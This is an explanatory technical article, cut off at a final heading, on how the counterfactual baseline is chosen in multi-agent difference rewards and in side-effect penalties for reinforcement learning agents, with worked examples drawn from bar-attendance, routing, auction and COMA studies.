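# Choosing the counterfactual baseline in difference rewards and side-effect penalties

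## What does it mean to compare an outcome with "what if I had not acted"?

Difference rewards and side-effect penalties are two machine learning techniques that judge an agent by comparing what happened with what would have happened had the agent not acted. This counterfactual outcome is called the baseline. Difference rewards use the comparison to measure what each member of a cooperative team contributed to a joint result, while side-effect penalties use it to penalise an agent for making unnecessary changes to the world. In both cases, the designer has to decide what "not acting" means, and different reasonable answers lead to different behaviour.

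People often reason this way about causes. Someone who blames the frost for killing the tomatoes usually means that the tomatoes would have lived without it. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) gives the general form as "If A had not occurred, C would not have occurred". Philosophers have argued for decades over whether that is an adequate account of causation.

The work on teams began around 1999 at NASA's Ames Research Center, where Wolpert and Tumer (1999) asked in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* how to turn one score for a whole system into separate goals for its parts. The work on side effects took shape in 2017 and 2018. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compared the world with one in which the AI was never turned on. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative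 reachability*, treated the baseline and how to measure distance from it as separate choices.

### Agents, states and rewards

Both techniques belong to reinforcement learning, in which a program uses numerical scores to improve its decisions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that interacts with an environment. The state is the situation at a given moment, such as where a robot and the furniture are in a room. When the agent takes an action, such as moving one square to the left, the environment enters a new state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and the agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

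The return is the sum of rewards over a whole run or from some moment onward. Many researchers multiply later rewards by a discount factor once for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1.

In this scheme, only the reward marks one outcome as better than another. This creates two difficulties, one for agents in teams and one for any agent acting in a world its designer cares about.

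### Shared scores and unmentioned vases

Agents in a cooperative team commonly all receive the same team reward. An agent that sees only this reward cannot readily tell how its own actions affected it, a difficulty known as multi-agent credit assignment. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) note in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* that this difficulty can lead to poor policies even with just a few agents.

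The same problem arises in teams of language models. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs in which a "Thinker" writes out reasoning and a "Solver" reads it and answers a mathematics problem. If both receive the same reward for a correct answer, training encourages the Thinker even when its reasoning was useless or the Solver succeeded despite it. In some pairings the Solver did better alone. Li and colleagues instead credited the Thinker with the joint score minus the score the Solver got by answering directly. On the test set MATH500, this raised accuracy over a shared reward by a modest 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for four base models trained with one common algorithm. Results on other test sets were mixed, and the method used extra computation.

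Scoring each agent only on its own results can lead to a worse outcome overall. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) gives an example in which two routers each have one packet to send. They can use a shared link, which costs x³ in total when x packets cross it, or each can use its own link at a cost of 2. A router that considers only its own packet prefers the shared link because it expects a cost of 1. If both routers choose the shared link, the total cost is 8, compared with 4 if each uses its own.

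A single agent has no credit to divide, but its reward function is usually incomplete. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) split the designer's ideal reward into one part about the task and another about how to treat the surroundings, whatever the task. The task part is relatively easy to write because the designer built the agent for that task. The other part would have to cover everything that should stay as it is.

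Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the gap with an agent that must get from one point to another as quickly as possible, with a vase on the shortest path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the agent walks through it. Armstrong and Levinstein had much more powerful systems in mind, which could follow an instruction to filter spam from an account by shutting down the internet. A general penalty on changing the world substitutes for the missing list of things to leave alone. Lindner and colleagues call it a coarse approximation, which works to the extent that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

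### The two formulas

The difference reward for agent i is

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a with cᵢ in place of aᵢ)

and the reward with a side-effect penalty is

r(s, a) − β · d(s, s′)

In the difference reward, the joint action a lists what every agent did, aᵢ is agent i's action, and G is the team reward. To compute the baseline, the designer replaces aᵢ with a default action cᵢ and keeps the other agents' actions and the state in which they acted the same.

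In the router example, let G be minus the total cost, and let the default action be to send nothing. Suppose the other router uses the shared link. If our router joins it, the total cost is 8, compared with 1 in the baseline, so D is −8 + 1 = −7. If our router takes its own link, the total cost is 3, so D is −3 + 1 = −2. Taking its own link is now the better choice, because the difference reward includes the delay our router causes to the other's packet as well as to its own.

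In the penalised reward, r(s, a) is the ordinary task reward for taking action a in state s, where a is now one agent's action. The baseline is a state, s′, and the deviation measure d turns the gap between the actual state and s′ into a number. The factor β sets how much that number weighs against the task. (The formula drops the time labels. Krakovna and colleagues apply d to the state that follows the action.)

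The factor β also has to separate intended effects from unintended ones. An agent that makes an omelette must break eggs, which is as irreversible as breaking a vase. With a suitable β, the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs, but the small gain from a shorter path does not outweigh the penalty for the vase. Armstrong and Levinstein use a formula of the same form, u − μR, but they cap the task term u and leave the penalty R uncapped, so that a large enough impact always outweighs success at the task.

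No one can observe what would have happened without the action, so it has to be calculated. Castellini and colleagues point out that a difference reward requires either full knowledge of the reward function or a simulator that can go back and try the default action, unless the designer trains a model to estimate the reward. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of small grid worlds for the same purpose. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) say a low-impact agent needs a prediction model, a default world and a measure of impact.

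### Subtracting a number and measuring a distance

Changing the baseline affects the formulas very differently, although each subtracts something that depends on it. Suppose an agent has three possible actions, which earn rewards of 1, 2 and 4 and leave the world at positions 0, 3 and 5 on a line.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Reward minus 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
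| Reward minus 4 | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| Position on the line | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Distance from 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Distance from 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Reward minus distance from 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Reward minus distance from 5 | −4 | 0 | 4 |

A difference reward is the team's reward minus what the team would have earned if agent i had taken a default action cᵢ instead of its actual action aᵢ. If actions A, B and C earn the team 1, 2 and 4, and the default would have earned 1, their difference rewards are 0, 1 and 3. If the default would have earned 4, they are −3, −2 and 0. C is best in both cases, and its lead over B is still 2, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent i did. Wolpert and Tumer use this to prove that such a reward is factored, meaning that any change in the agent's action that raises its own reward also raises the team reward.

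*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in teams of language models. The paper examines the practice of measuring an agent's credit by replacing its message with an empty one. Compared with the true value of each message, this shifts the credit of every message the agent could have written at that point by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. But the shift varies over the conversation, so comparing credit between agents or between moments can mislead a designer.

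If the ranking never changes, the purpose of subtracting a baseline is to make learning easier. Suppose an agent's choice adds either 1 or 2 to the team reward, while the other agents together add anything from 0 to 100. The agent might see a score of 58 after its worse choice, because the others added 57, and a score of 43 after its better choice, because the others added 41. With a default action that adds nothing, the difference reward is 1 for the worse choice and 2 for the better one. An agent's learnability is how strongly its reward responds to its own action compared with the actions of others. Different default actions can give different learnability, and a poor one can slow an agent's learning without changing its goal.

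A side-effect penalty measures distance from the baseline, so changing the baseline does change the goal. With a baseline of 0, the three outcomes are at distances 0, 3 and 5, so A disturbs the world least. With a baseline of 5, the distances are 5, 2 and 0, so C disturbs it least. The order reverses even though the actions and their results are the same. In the last two rows of the table, where β is 1, the best action overall switches from A to C.

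The reversal occurs because a distance counts departures in both directions as positive. If d were the signed difference, position minus baseline, moving the baseline would shift all three numbers equally, as in a difference reward. A smaller β can hide the reversal. When β is below 0.6 in this example, action C scores highest with either baseline because the task reward outweighs the penalty, but a penalty that weak no longer restrains the agent in this choice.

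The two fields therefore use "baseline" for different purposes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that in the side-effects literature the baseline is a reference point for measuring impact, not a value to judge performance against. An odd default action in a difference reward may slow training, whereas an odd baseline in a penalty can lead an agent to learn the wrong behavior, even if it learns quickly and well.

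### What "not acting" leaves open

Any baseline has to settle what replaces the agent's action, how long the replacement lasts, and whether anyone else may react to it.

The usual replacement for the agent's action is a no-op, which Krakovna and colleagues define as an action with the same effect as the agent being off for that step. Using a no-op is less drastic than removing the agent. Lindner and colleagues note that a world in which the agent only performs no-ops can differ from one in which nobody deployed it, because its presence alone can matter. For example, a robot standing still in a corridor is in people's way. Removing an agent may also fail to give a usable comparison. Li and colleagues could remove the Thinker from their Thinker-Solver pairs, but without the Solver there was no final answer to score, so they had to credit the Solver by another rule.

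Letting someone choose the replacement action late also allows abuse. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about pricing the risk of an AI agent's actions, writes the default action into the contract so that the operator cannot wait to see the charge and then pick the default that makes the agent's effect look smallest.

The length of the imagined inaction matters because effects outlast the actions that caused them. For example, a robot might push a box into a corner and then stand still for an hour. If the baseline replaces only the robot's last action, the actual and imagined worlds are identical, so the comparison finds no effect. If the baseline replaces everything since the start, the box never leaves the middle of the room in the imagined world, and the whole displacement counts. Naiff and Goel also describe a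 comparison with a world in which the agent stops acting from now on. This requires a forecast, whereas the other comparisons require working out what would have happened if the past had been different.

Wolpert and Tumer faced the same issue in their network, where one routing decision affects later traffic. Their full method replaces everything the decision would influence, which they call its effect set. In their experiments they could only estimate this set roughly, and they left out, among other things, how one router's choice changes what other routers later learn.

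Imagining that an agent had not acted raises the question of whether others may react to the change. Wolpert and Tumer edit the record of what happened by setting the relevant entries to zero, then compute the score again with everything else unchanged. They do not ask how the system would really have developed, so the edited history may be one that could never occur. They regard this as a strength, since the calculation needs only the record and the scoring function.

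Chen and colleagues instead return a team of language models to an earlier point, substitute a different message and let the remaining agents continue from there. This replay is exact only if the written record contains everything that affects what happens next. Text-based teams can meet that condition, but physical environments can seldom be reset.

The choice of baseline can change the answer a lot. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis. In one run the treatment failed, but it would have had an estimated 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given a different treatment. The researchers attributed 45.6% of this effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards,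 and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition. A baseline that held everyone's later decisions fixed would miss the part that comes from those decisions. It might not recover the other 54.4% either, because effects measured separately do not always add up to the total.

People can react to an AI's absence too. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a world without their AI by imagining that its start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They concede in a footnote that if the signal failed, the humans would probably just try to turn the AI on again.

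## Which fixed default action should a difference reward subtract?

When all agents choose once and simultaneously, the default action affects how easily an agent learns but doesn't change which action its difference reward favours. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains*, compared three defaults in a simulated team of 60 agents. The team quickly reached the best possible result with one default, but with another it did about as badly as when every agent received the team reward.

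### The wonderful life utility

Wolpert and Tumer call their difference reward the wonderful life utility, after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. They call replacing the agent's action "clamping" and the default action cᵢ the "clamping parameter". It is the only free parameter in the reward's formula. The designer sets it in advance, and it stays the same whatever the agent does.

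Wolpert and Tumer started with a default that removes the agent, as in the film. They write each action as a list of numbers. For an agent that picks one of seven nights to visit a bar, the list has a 1 for the chosen night and a 0 for each of the others, so seven zeros mean staying at home. In their 1999 report, they noted that a designer should choose the default that makes learning easiest, but they used zeros for simplicity. They tested the alternatives two years later.

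### Why the ranking of actions never changes

Let a₋ᵢ stand for what all the other agents do, and suppose agent i considers switching from action x to action y. Its difference reward changes by

D(y) − D(x) = [G(y, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] − [G(x, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)]
= G(y, a₋ᵢ) − G(x, a₋ᵢ)

The default term appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. The agent's reward therefore changes by the same amount as the team reward, which makes it factored. The proof requires only that the default not depend on the agent's choice between x and y, and that the others' actions stay the same when the agent switches. The second condition holds when everyone chooses at once, but it can fail over many steps, where one action influences what others do later.

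The bar problem gives a concrete case. It is a variant of a puzzle by the economist Brian Arthur, in which people want to go to a bar but not when it is too crowded. Wolpert and Tumer score a night with y visitors as

φ(y) = y · exp(−y/c)

where c sets the ideal attendance. With c = 3, a night is worth most when three people come. The team reward is the sum of the scores of all nights.

Suppose there are only two nights, and two other people go on night 1 and five on night 2. If our agent picks night 1, the team reward is φ(3) + φ(5), or about 2.05. If it picks night 2, the team reward is φ(2) + φ(6), or about 1.84, which is 0.21 lower. If the default is staying at home, the designer subtracts φ(2) + φ(5), about 1.97, from both figures. The rewards become 0.08 and −0.13, which are still 0.21 apart. Any other fixed default would subtract some other amount from both figures, leaving the gap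 unchanged.

Subtraction is only one way to get a factored reward. Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, proves that a reward is factored exactly when, for each fixed set of actions by the other agents, it is a strictly increasing function of the team reward. The team reward itself is therefore factored, and so is twice the team reward, so factoredness cannot be the reason to prefer a difference reward over the team reward. Wolpert and Tumer acknowledge this in their work on routing.

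Factoredness also doesn't guarantee the best team result. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and the team earns 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and nothing if they differ. If both currently choose B, either agent would lower the team reward by switching alone. A factored reward therefore gives each agent a reason to stay with B, whatever the default action is. Factored rewards do guarantee that when every agent has made its best choice given the others' choices, no single agent could improve the team's result by changing its own.

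### How the default affects learning

An agent can try only one night each week, and the other people may change their plans between weeks. Suppose that in week 2 the two people who went on night 1 stay away, while the five who went on night 2 go again. The agent's possible rewards are then as follows.

| | Week 1, night 1 | Week 1, night 2 | Week 2, night 1 | Week 2, night 2 | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
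| Team reward | 2.05 | 1.84 | 1.66 | 0.81 | 1.4 |
| Default: stay at home | 0.08 | −0.13 | 0.72 | −0.13 | 2.3 |
| Default: attend both nights | 0.13 | −0.08 | 0.13 | −0.72 | 2.3 |
| Default: half a visit to each night | 0.08 | −0.13 | 0.36 | −0.49 | 3.3 |

In every row, night 1 beats night 2 by 0.21 in week 1 and by 0.85 in week 2. But suppose the agent tries night 2 in week 1 and night 1 in week 2. Its team reward is 1.84 and then 1.66, so night 2 wrongly appears better. With a difference reward that uses any of the three defaults, night 1 gets the higher reward.

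Learnability puts a number on this. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, define it for a pair of actions, as a ratio. In simplified form it is

learnability = |average reward for x − average reward for y| ÷ √(average variance)

The averages are over the other agents' possible actions. The variance measures how much the reward for a given action changes with what the other agents do, and the formula averages this variance over the agent's own actions.

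For the last column of the table, we assume that the two weeks are equally likely and that the agent tries both nights equally often. With staying at home as the default, the average reward is 0.40 for night 1 and −0.13 for night 2, a gap of 0.53. The reward for night 1 is 0.32 above or below its average, depending on the week, while the reward for night 2 doesn't vary. Dividing the gap by the square root of the average variance, 0.23, gives about 2.3.

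The gap of 0.53 is the same in every row, so the default affects only the noise. Staying at home and attending both nights each put all the variation into the reward for one of the two actions. A default of half a visit to each night produces less noise because it splits the variation between the two rewards. Variance depends on squares, so two moderate swings add less to it than one large swing.

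In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), Wolpert and Tumer use the inverse idea, opacity, which is how much the reward changes when the other agents act differently, relative to how much it changes when the agent itself does. They prove that high opacity limits how well an agent can be expected to choose. Low opacity removes that limit, but an agent with a poor learning method may still choose badly.

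Stock options illustrate the idea. They align an employee's interests with the company's, but they usually work better in small companies, because an employee of a large company can hardly see the effect of their own work on the share price.

### Sixty agents and seven nights

An earlier version of the bar experiment, in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 2000), had 168 agents. Wolpert and Tumer used 60 in their 2001 comparison of defaults. Each agent picked one of seven nights every week, with c = 3.

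Under the formula for φ, the best arrangement puts three agents on each of six nights and the remaining 42 on the seventh, for a team reward of about 6.62. The crowded night contributes almost nothing, but an agent moving from it to one of the other six nights would lower the team reward by about 0.05. Spreading the agents evenly over the week gives only about 3.45.

Wolpert and Tumer kept the learning method simple so that differences in the results would come from the rewards. Each agent estimated the reward for each night from its own past visits, giving recent weeks more weight. It usually picked a night with a high estimate but sometimes tried others. Before learning began, all agents chose nights at random for a while to collect initial data.

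The researchers compared the team reward and three difference rewards, each with a different default action: staying at home (all zeros), attending every night (all ones), or the average action, which is one-seventh of a visit to each night. They averaged the results over 100 runs.

They then changed the problem so that each agent attended two, three, four, five or six nights a week. Agents still had seven options, each a different set of nights, and the average action became an equal fraction of a visit to every night. To keep crowding at a similar level, they raised c in steps from 3 to 15.

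| | One night a week | Three nights a week | Six nights a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: average action | Rapidly reaches the optimum | Close to the optimum | Still good |
| Default: stay at home | Quite good | Slightly worse than with one night | Below the average action |
| Default: attend every night | Very poor | Almost as good as staying at home | As good as the average action |
| Team reward | Very poor | Well below all three defaults | Falls further behind |

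These entries follow Wolpert and Tumer's descriptions of their plots. They printed no scores for the individual rewards, so the order of the rewards is clearer than the size of the differences. The values 6.62 and 3.45 come from the formula, not from the plots.

The poor result for attending every night shows that subtracting a baseline doesn't always help, and the formulas suggest why. If an agent goes out on one night and the default is staying at home, the other six nights are the same in the actual and imagined outcomes, so they cancel and the agent's reward depends only on attendance on its own night. If the default is attending every night, the agent's own night cancels instead. Its reward then depends on the six nights it did not attend, so it has to learn about its choice from fluctuations in attendance on those nights.

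The same reasoning explains why the ranking changes as agents go out more often. An agent that attends six nights a week has six nights left in its reward if the default is staying at home, but only one if the default is attending every night. For an agent that attends three nights, the numbers are three and four, and the two defaults perform almost equally well. How well a default performs therefore depends on how close it is to what agents typically do.

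Subtracting the average action makes an agent's reward depend on all seven nights, but the default's effect on each night is small because it adds only a fraction of a visitor. The average action did best even though Wolpert and Tumer used a rough version of it. They gave all 60 agents the same average, taken from the random choices before learning began, and did not update it as the agents developed preferences. Their theory recommends an average based on the agent's own behaviour, but this creates a difficulty because the default then changes as the agent learns.

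The choice of default mattered more in larger teams. Wolpert and Tumer repeated the one-night experiment with different numbers of agents, up to roughly 300 judging by the axis of their plot, and measured performance after 500 weeks. Agents with the team reward did adequately in small teams but much worse in large ones. With difference rewards, performance fell much less as the team grew, although the size of the drop depended on the default.

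The default also affected how carefully the designer had to tune how often agents tried nights other than their current favourite. With the average action as the default, performance stayed good over a wide range of settings and fell only when choices became almost random. With staying at home as the default, agents had to experiment enough, and the range of good settings was narrower. The team reward and the default of attending every night did worse at every setting and had an even narrower range.

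These results come from one stylised problem with very simple learners, but results from other tasks support the main comparison with the team reward. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari (2003) had 20 agents each place one item in a bin, aiming to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, 72% of runs with a zero default were within one bin of the best value, compared with none with the team reward.

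A fixed default has limits too. Tumer and Wolpert tested one in a task where each agent decides whether to include its own faulty measuring device in a combined reading. As the number of devices grew towards 1,000, results improved no faster than they did when agents chose at random. Only a reward that subtracted an average over the agent's possible actions took advantage of the larger selection.

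In theory, too, not every baseline is guaranteed to help. Li and colleagues, who study pairs of language models, treat the shared reward as the case where the designer subtracts zero. Their proof that a counterfactual term improves on the shared reward covers only terms that meet a further condition.

### Can the default be an impossible action?

In Wolpert and Tumer's one-night bar problem, each agent had to pick exactly one night, so no agent could take any of the three default actions. Staying home and attending every night both broke that rule, and an agent can't make one-seventh of a visit.

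An impossible default action does no harm, because no agent ever takes it. The designer uses it only to calculate the number to subtract, and the proof that the reward is factored does not require that number to describe a possible event. However, the team reward must be defined for the impossible action. In the bar problem it is, because φ can be calculated for fractions, and φ(2.5) is about 1.09. A simulator that moves whole people between nights could not calculate the reward for a fractional attendance.

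A designer who has to estimate the team's results from experience faces a related problem. Huang (2026), in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, trained simulated cars to drive close together past oncoming vehicles, with a steering angle as each agent's action. A neural network learned to estimate the team's long-term reward for any combination of angles, and the method used it to estimate what that reward would have been under a default action.

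Huang compared three default actions in a scenario with three cars and two obstacles: an angle of zero, the mean of 32 of the agent's past actions, and a single past action picked at random. The random past action gave the best results. Huang argues that a network's estimates are unreliable for actions the agent has rarely tried. The mean of past actions can easily be one of these. If a car sometimes swerves left and sometimes right, the mean is to drive straight ahead, which the car may almost never do.

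This result seems to conflict with the success of the average action in the bar problem, but Wolpert and Tumer could calculate the exact team reward for a fractional visit, while Huang's method relied on a learned estimate. Huang's evidence is thin, since it comes from three runs per method in one scenario. Still, it suggests that impossible or unusual defaults are safe when the designer has a formula for the team reward, but risky when the designer has only a model trained on past behaviour.

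Defaults also differ in how much information they require. In the one-night bar problem, an agent whose default is staying at home needs to know only how many people came on the night it attended. If it counts eight visitors including itself, its reward is φ(8) − φ(7), or about −0.12. If the default is attending every night, the agent needs the attendance on the other six nights. Using the average action as the default requires the attendance on all seven nights, as does the team reward, so someone has to collect the figures centrally and send them to every agent.

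Staying at home may therefore be the better default where communication is resource-intensive or unreliable, even though the average action gave better results. Castellini and colleagues describe the choice of default as potentially problematic.

### Removing the agent and charging for externalities

Removing the agent seems like the most principled default, because the difference then measures what the agent's presence added. Economists use the same comparison to deal with externalities, which are effects on other people that a decision-maker has no personal reason to consider. They charge each person for the harm their participation causes everyone else.

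Nisan (2007), in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, explains this with an auction. One bidder values an item at 10 and another at 7. The first bidder wins and pays 7, the value the second bidder loses by not getting the item, so the winner gains 3.

A bidder's gain in this auction equals a difference reward in which the bids are the actions and the team reward is the item's value to its new owner. With both bids, the team reward is 10. If the first bidder's bid is replaced by a default of no bid, the item goes to the second bidder and the team reward is 7, so the first bidder's difference reward is 3. The second bidder's difference reward is 0, the same as a losing bidder's gain, because the team reward is 10 with or without its bid.

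The auction belongs to a large family of payment rules known as Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms. In each of them, participants report how much they value the possible outcomes, and the organiser picks the outcome with the highest total value. Participant i then pays

hᵢ(reports of the others) − total value of the outcome to the others

Adding the participant's own value for the outcome gives a net gain of

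total value to everyone − hᵢ(reports of the others)

The participant cannot influence hᵢ, so it has no strategic effect, as Nisan points out. The participant can gain more only by raising the total value, and an honest report does that best. hᵢ has the same role as the baseline in a difference reward, and the proof above works for the same reason.

If hᵢ is zero, every participant ends up with the total value, which corresponds to giving each agent the team reward. The version that charges people for the harm they cause sets hᵢ to the highest total value that the others could have had without participant i. It is named after Edward Clarke, who published *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* in 1971.

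Nisan gives two reasons for preferring Clarke's version. First, the organiser never pays anyone, whereas with hᵢ at zero it has to pay out large sums. In the auction, the losing bidder would receive 10. Second, nobody ends up worse off by taking part, as long as no outcome has a negative value for anybody. These are good reasons in an auction with human bidders, but they don't apply to software agents whose rewards are only numbers and who cannot refuse to take part.

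Economic theory has little to offer on noise, because it usually assumes that people find and take the best option, however small its advantage. Groves states this assumption explicitly in *Incentives in Teams* (1973). He studied how the head of an organisation could pay managers to report honestly and act in the interest of the whole. One arrangement he considered was profit-sharing, in which everyone receives a fixed salary plus a share of the organisation's total profit.

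Like the team reward, profit-sharing gives employees the right incentive in principle. Groves noted that it does not distinguish good performers from poor ones. In a footnote, he wrote that one might expect a larger share to motivate people more strongly, but his method could not address this. He wrote that most economic theory assumes a producer will act "as long as an extra penny can be gained".

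A learning agent cannot act on a difference in reward that it cannot detect. In the bar problem, staying at home is the default that corresponds to charging agents for externalities, and it did worse than the average action for every number of nights. Both defaults gave agents equally correct incentives, so the theory of incentives gives no reason to expect this difference.

Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari found a much larger difference in a simulation of 100 people choosing formats for their home music systems. Each person used three of four formats and was happier when friends used the same ones. A format also became cheaper as more people adopted it. The researchers kept the learning method the same and compared a default of using no formats with a default of using all four. The rules did not allow anyone to use all four, but that default outperformed using none by a factor of more than 100.

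The researchers got this default by setting the action to zero, as they had done in the bar problem. But here an action recorded the one format that a person did not use, so zero meant that the person used all four. Whether zero means doing nothing therefore depends on how the programmer encodes the actions. Using all four also happened to be a good default for this problem, because someone who uses three formats is one format away from using them all but three away from using none.

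## Should the default be the agent's own average behaviour?

Subtracting the average result over an agent's own likely actions gives the least noisy difference reward. But this average shifts as the agent learns, so it is awkward to use as a reward. It works better as a gradient baseline, a number that the training algorithm subtracts in each update to reduce noise without changing the agent's goal. Working out the average is the harder problem, because it depends on the results of actions the agent didn't take. In several recent experiments, rerunning the situation to find those results worked better than training a network to predict them.

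### The aristocrat utility

Wolpert and Tumer looked for the difference reward with the lowest opacity and arrived at what they call the aristocrat utility:

AUᵢ = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Σ_b pᵢ(b) · G(b, a₋ᵢ)

Here pᵢ(b) is the probability that agent i chooses action b. The sum is a policy-average baseline: the average team reward over agent i's possible actions, weighted by these probabilities, with the other agents' actions held fixed. If actions A, B and C give the team rewards of 1, 2 and 4, and the agent chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the baseline is 1.9. The aristocrat utility is then −0.9 for A, 0.1 for B and 2.1 for C.

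Using the average action as a fixed default requires calculating the team reward only once. The aristocrat utility requires calculating it once for each possible action, but it never uses an action the agent can't take.

To see why it has the least noise, suppose the designer subtracts the policy average plus another term h, which may depend on the other agents' actions but not on agent i's. As with any difference reward, the gap between the agent's actions stays the same. If the agents choose independently, the noise becomes

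average variance = average variance with the aristocrat utility + variance of h

Adding any varying function h of the other agents' actions to the aristocrat utility makes the reward noisier. The aristocrat utility averages to zero over the agent's own actions whatever the others do, so nothing offsets the variance of h.

In the two-week bar example, the aristocrat utility is 0.10 for night 1 and −0.10 for night 2 in the first week, and 0.42 and −0.42 in the second. Its learnability is 3.31. Using the fixed average action, half a visit to each night, as the default is almost as good, with a learnability of 3.28, compared with 2.3 for staying at home. Wolpert and Tumer recommend the fixed average action as an approximation to the aristocrat utility and expect it to work well when the team reward changes smoothly.

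### Why the average makes an awkward reward

The probabilities in the formula describe the agent's current behaviour. When a designer rewards the agent with its aristocrat utility, the agent learns to act differently and the probabilities change. The reward then no longer matches the aristocrat utility for the agent's new behaviour, a mismatch known as the self-consistency problem.

Suppose the agent in the example above keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, as the agents in the bar problem did. It tries B early on and records 0.1. It then discovers C and soon chooses it 98% of the time, with 1% each for A and B. The policy average rises to 3.95, so C now earns only 0.05. The agent's estimate for B is still 0.1, so it wrongly concludes that B is better than C. It discovers the mistake when it tries B again and receives −1.95, but by then the reward for C has also changed.

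The aristocrat utility also doesn't measure whether an agent's behaviour as a whole is improving, because the utility's average over the agent's own policy is always zero, however often the agent chooses C.

Wolpert and Tumer say there are ways around the problem, but they found it easier in practice to use a fixed default, which doesn't depend on the agent's probabilities.

### How COMA uses the average

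Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid the self-consistency problem with a method they call COMA. It is a policy-gradient method, which means that it adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. After each action, the training program changes the policy's parameters by an amount proportional to

∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ) × signal

where πᵢ(aᵢ) is the probability that agent i's policy gave to the action it took. The term ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ) is the direction of change that makes this action more likely. A positive signal moves the policy in that direction, and a negative one moves it the opposite way.

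COMA's signal is the advantage:

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b) · Q(s, (b, a₋ᵢ))

It has the same form as the aristocrat utility, with Q in place of the team reward. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agents take joint action a in state s and follow their current policies from then on, so it includes delayed effects. A neural network called the critic learns to estimate it. COMA calculates the advantage as follows:

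1. The critic estimates the return for every action agent i could have taken, with the state and the other agents' actions unchanged.
2. The program averages these estimates, weighting each by the probability of that action under the agent's current policy.
3. It subtracts the average from the estimate for the action the agent took.

Suppose the critic's estimates for the three actions are 1, 2 and 4. The policy stores a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. The component of ∇ log π for C's score is 0.8 (1 minus C's probability) if the agent chose C and −0.2 otherwise.

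| Action taken | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Critic's estimate | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Advantage (estimate minus 1.9) | −0.9 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Change to C's score, using the estimate | −0.2 | −0.4 | 3.2 |
| Change to C's score, using the advantage | 0.18 | −0.02 | 1.68 |

The probability-weighted average change is 0.42 in both of the last two rows, so the policy moves towards C equally fast on average, but the baseline reduces the variance from 1.94 to 0.40. The reduction is larger when other agents have more effect on the estimates. If their actions added 50 to all three estimates, the changes without a baseline would range from −10.4 to 43.2, while those with the baseline would be the same as before.

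### Why the baseline adds no bias

The two averages match because a baseline b that doesn't depend on the action taken contributes nothing to the expected update. Since π · ∇ log π = ∇π, its expected contribution (apart from the minus sign) is

Σ_x πᵢ(x) · ∇ log πᵢ(x) · b = b · Σ_x ∇πᵢ(x) = b · ∇(Σ_x πᵢ(x)) = b · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of ∇ log π is 0. In the example, the average for C's score is 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

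The baseline b may depend on the state, the other agents' actions and even agent i's policy, as long as it doesn't depend on the action agent i sampled. It is therefore harmless here for the average to change as the policy changes. For each update, the program recalculates the average from the current policy and treats it as a constant. The agent keeps no old estimates that could go out of date.

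The proof covers only the subtracted term. An inaccurate average adds no bias, but the critic also estimates the value of the action the agent took. If the critic is wrong about how much better C is than A, it will mislead the agent. Foerster and colleagues prove that COMA reaches a local optimum, but only if the critic meets strict conditions.

They needed a critic because they trained agents in the video game StarCraft, which they could not easily rewind to try another action. Each agent controlled one soldier or vehicle in a small battle and saw only as far as its weapon could reach. The researchers compared COMA with a version that had the same kind of critic but subtracted one average for the whole state, without holding the other agents' actions fixed. Over 35 training runs, COMA won more often in all four scenarios (87% against 83%, 81% against 71%, 82% against 76%, and 47% against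 39%). The 95% intervals overlap in three of the four, but COMA also learned faster.

### Learning the reward instead of the return

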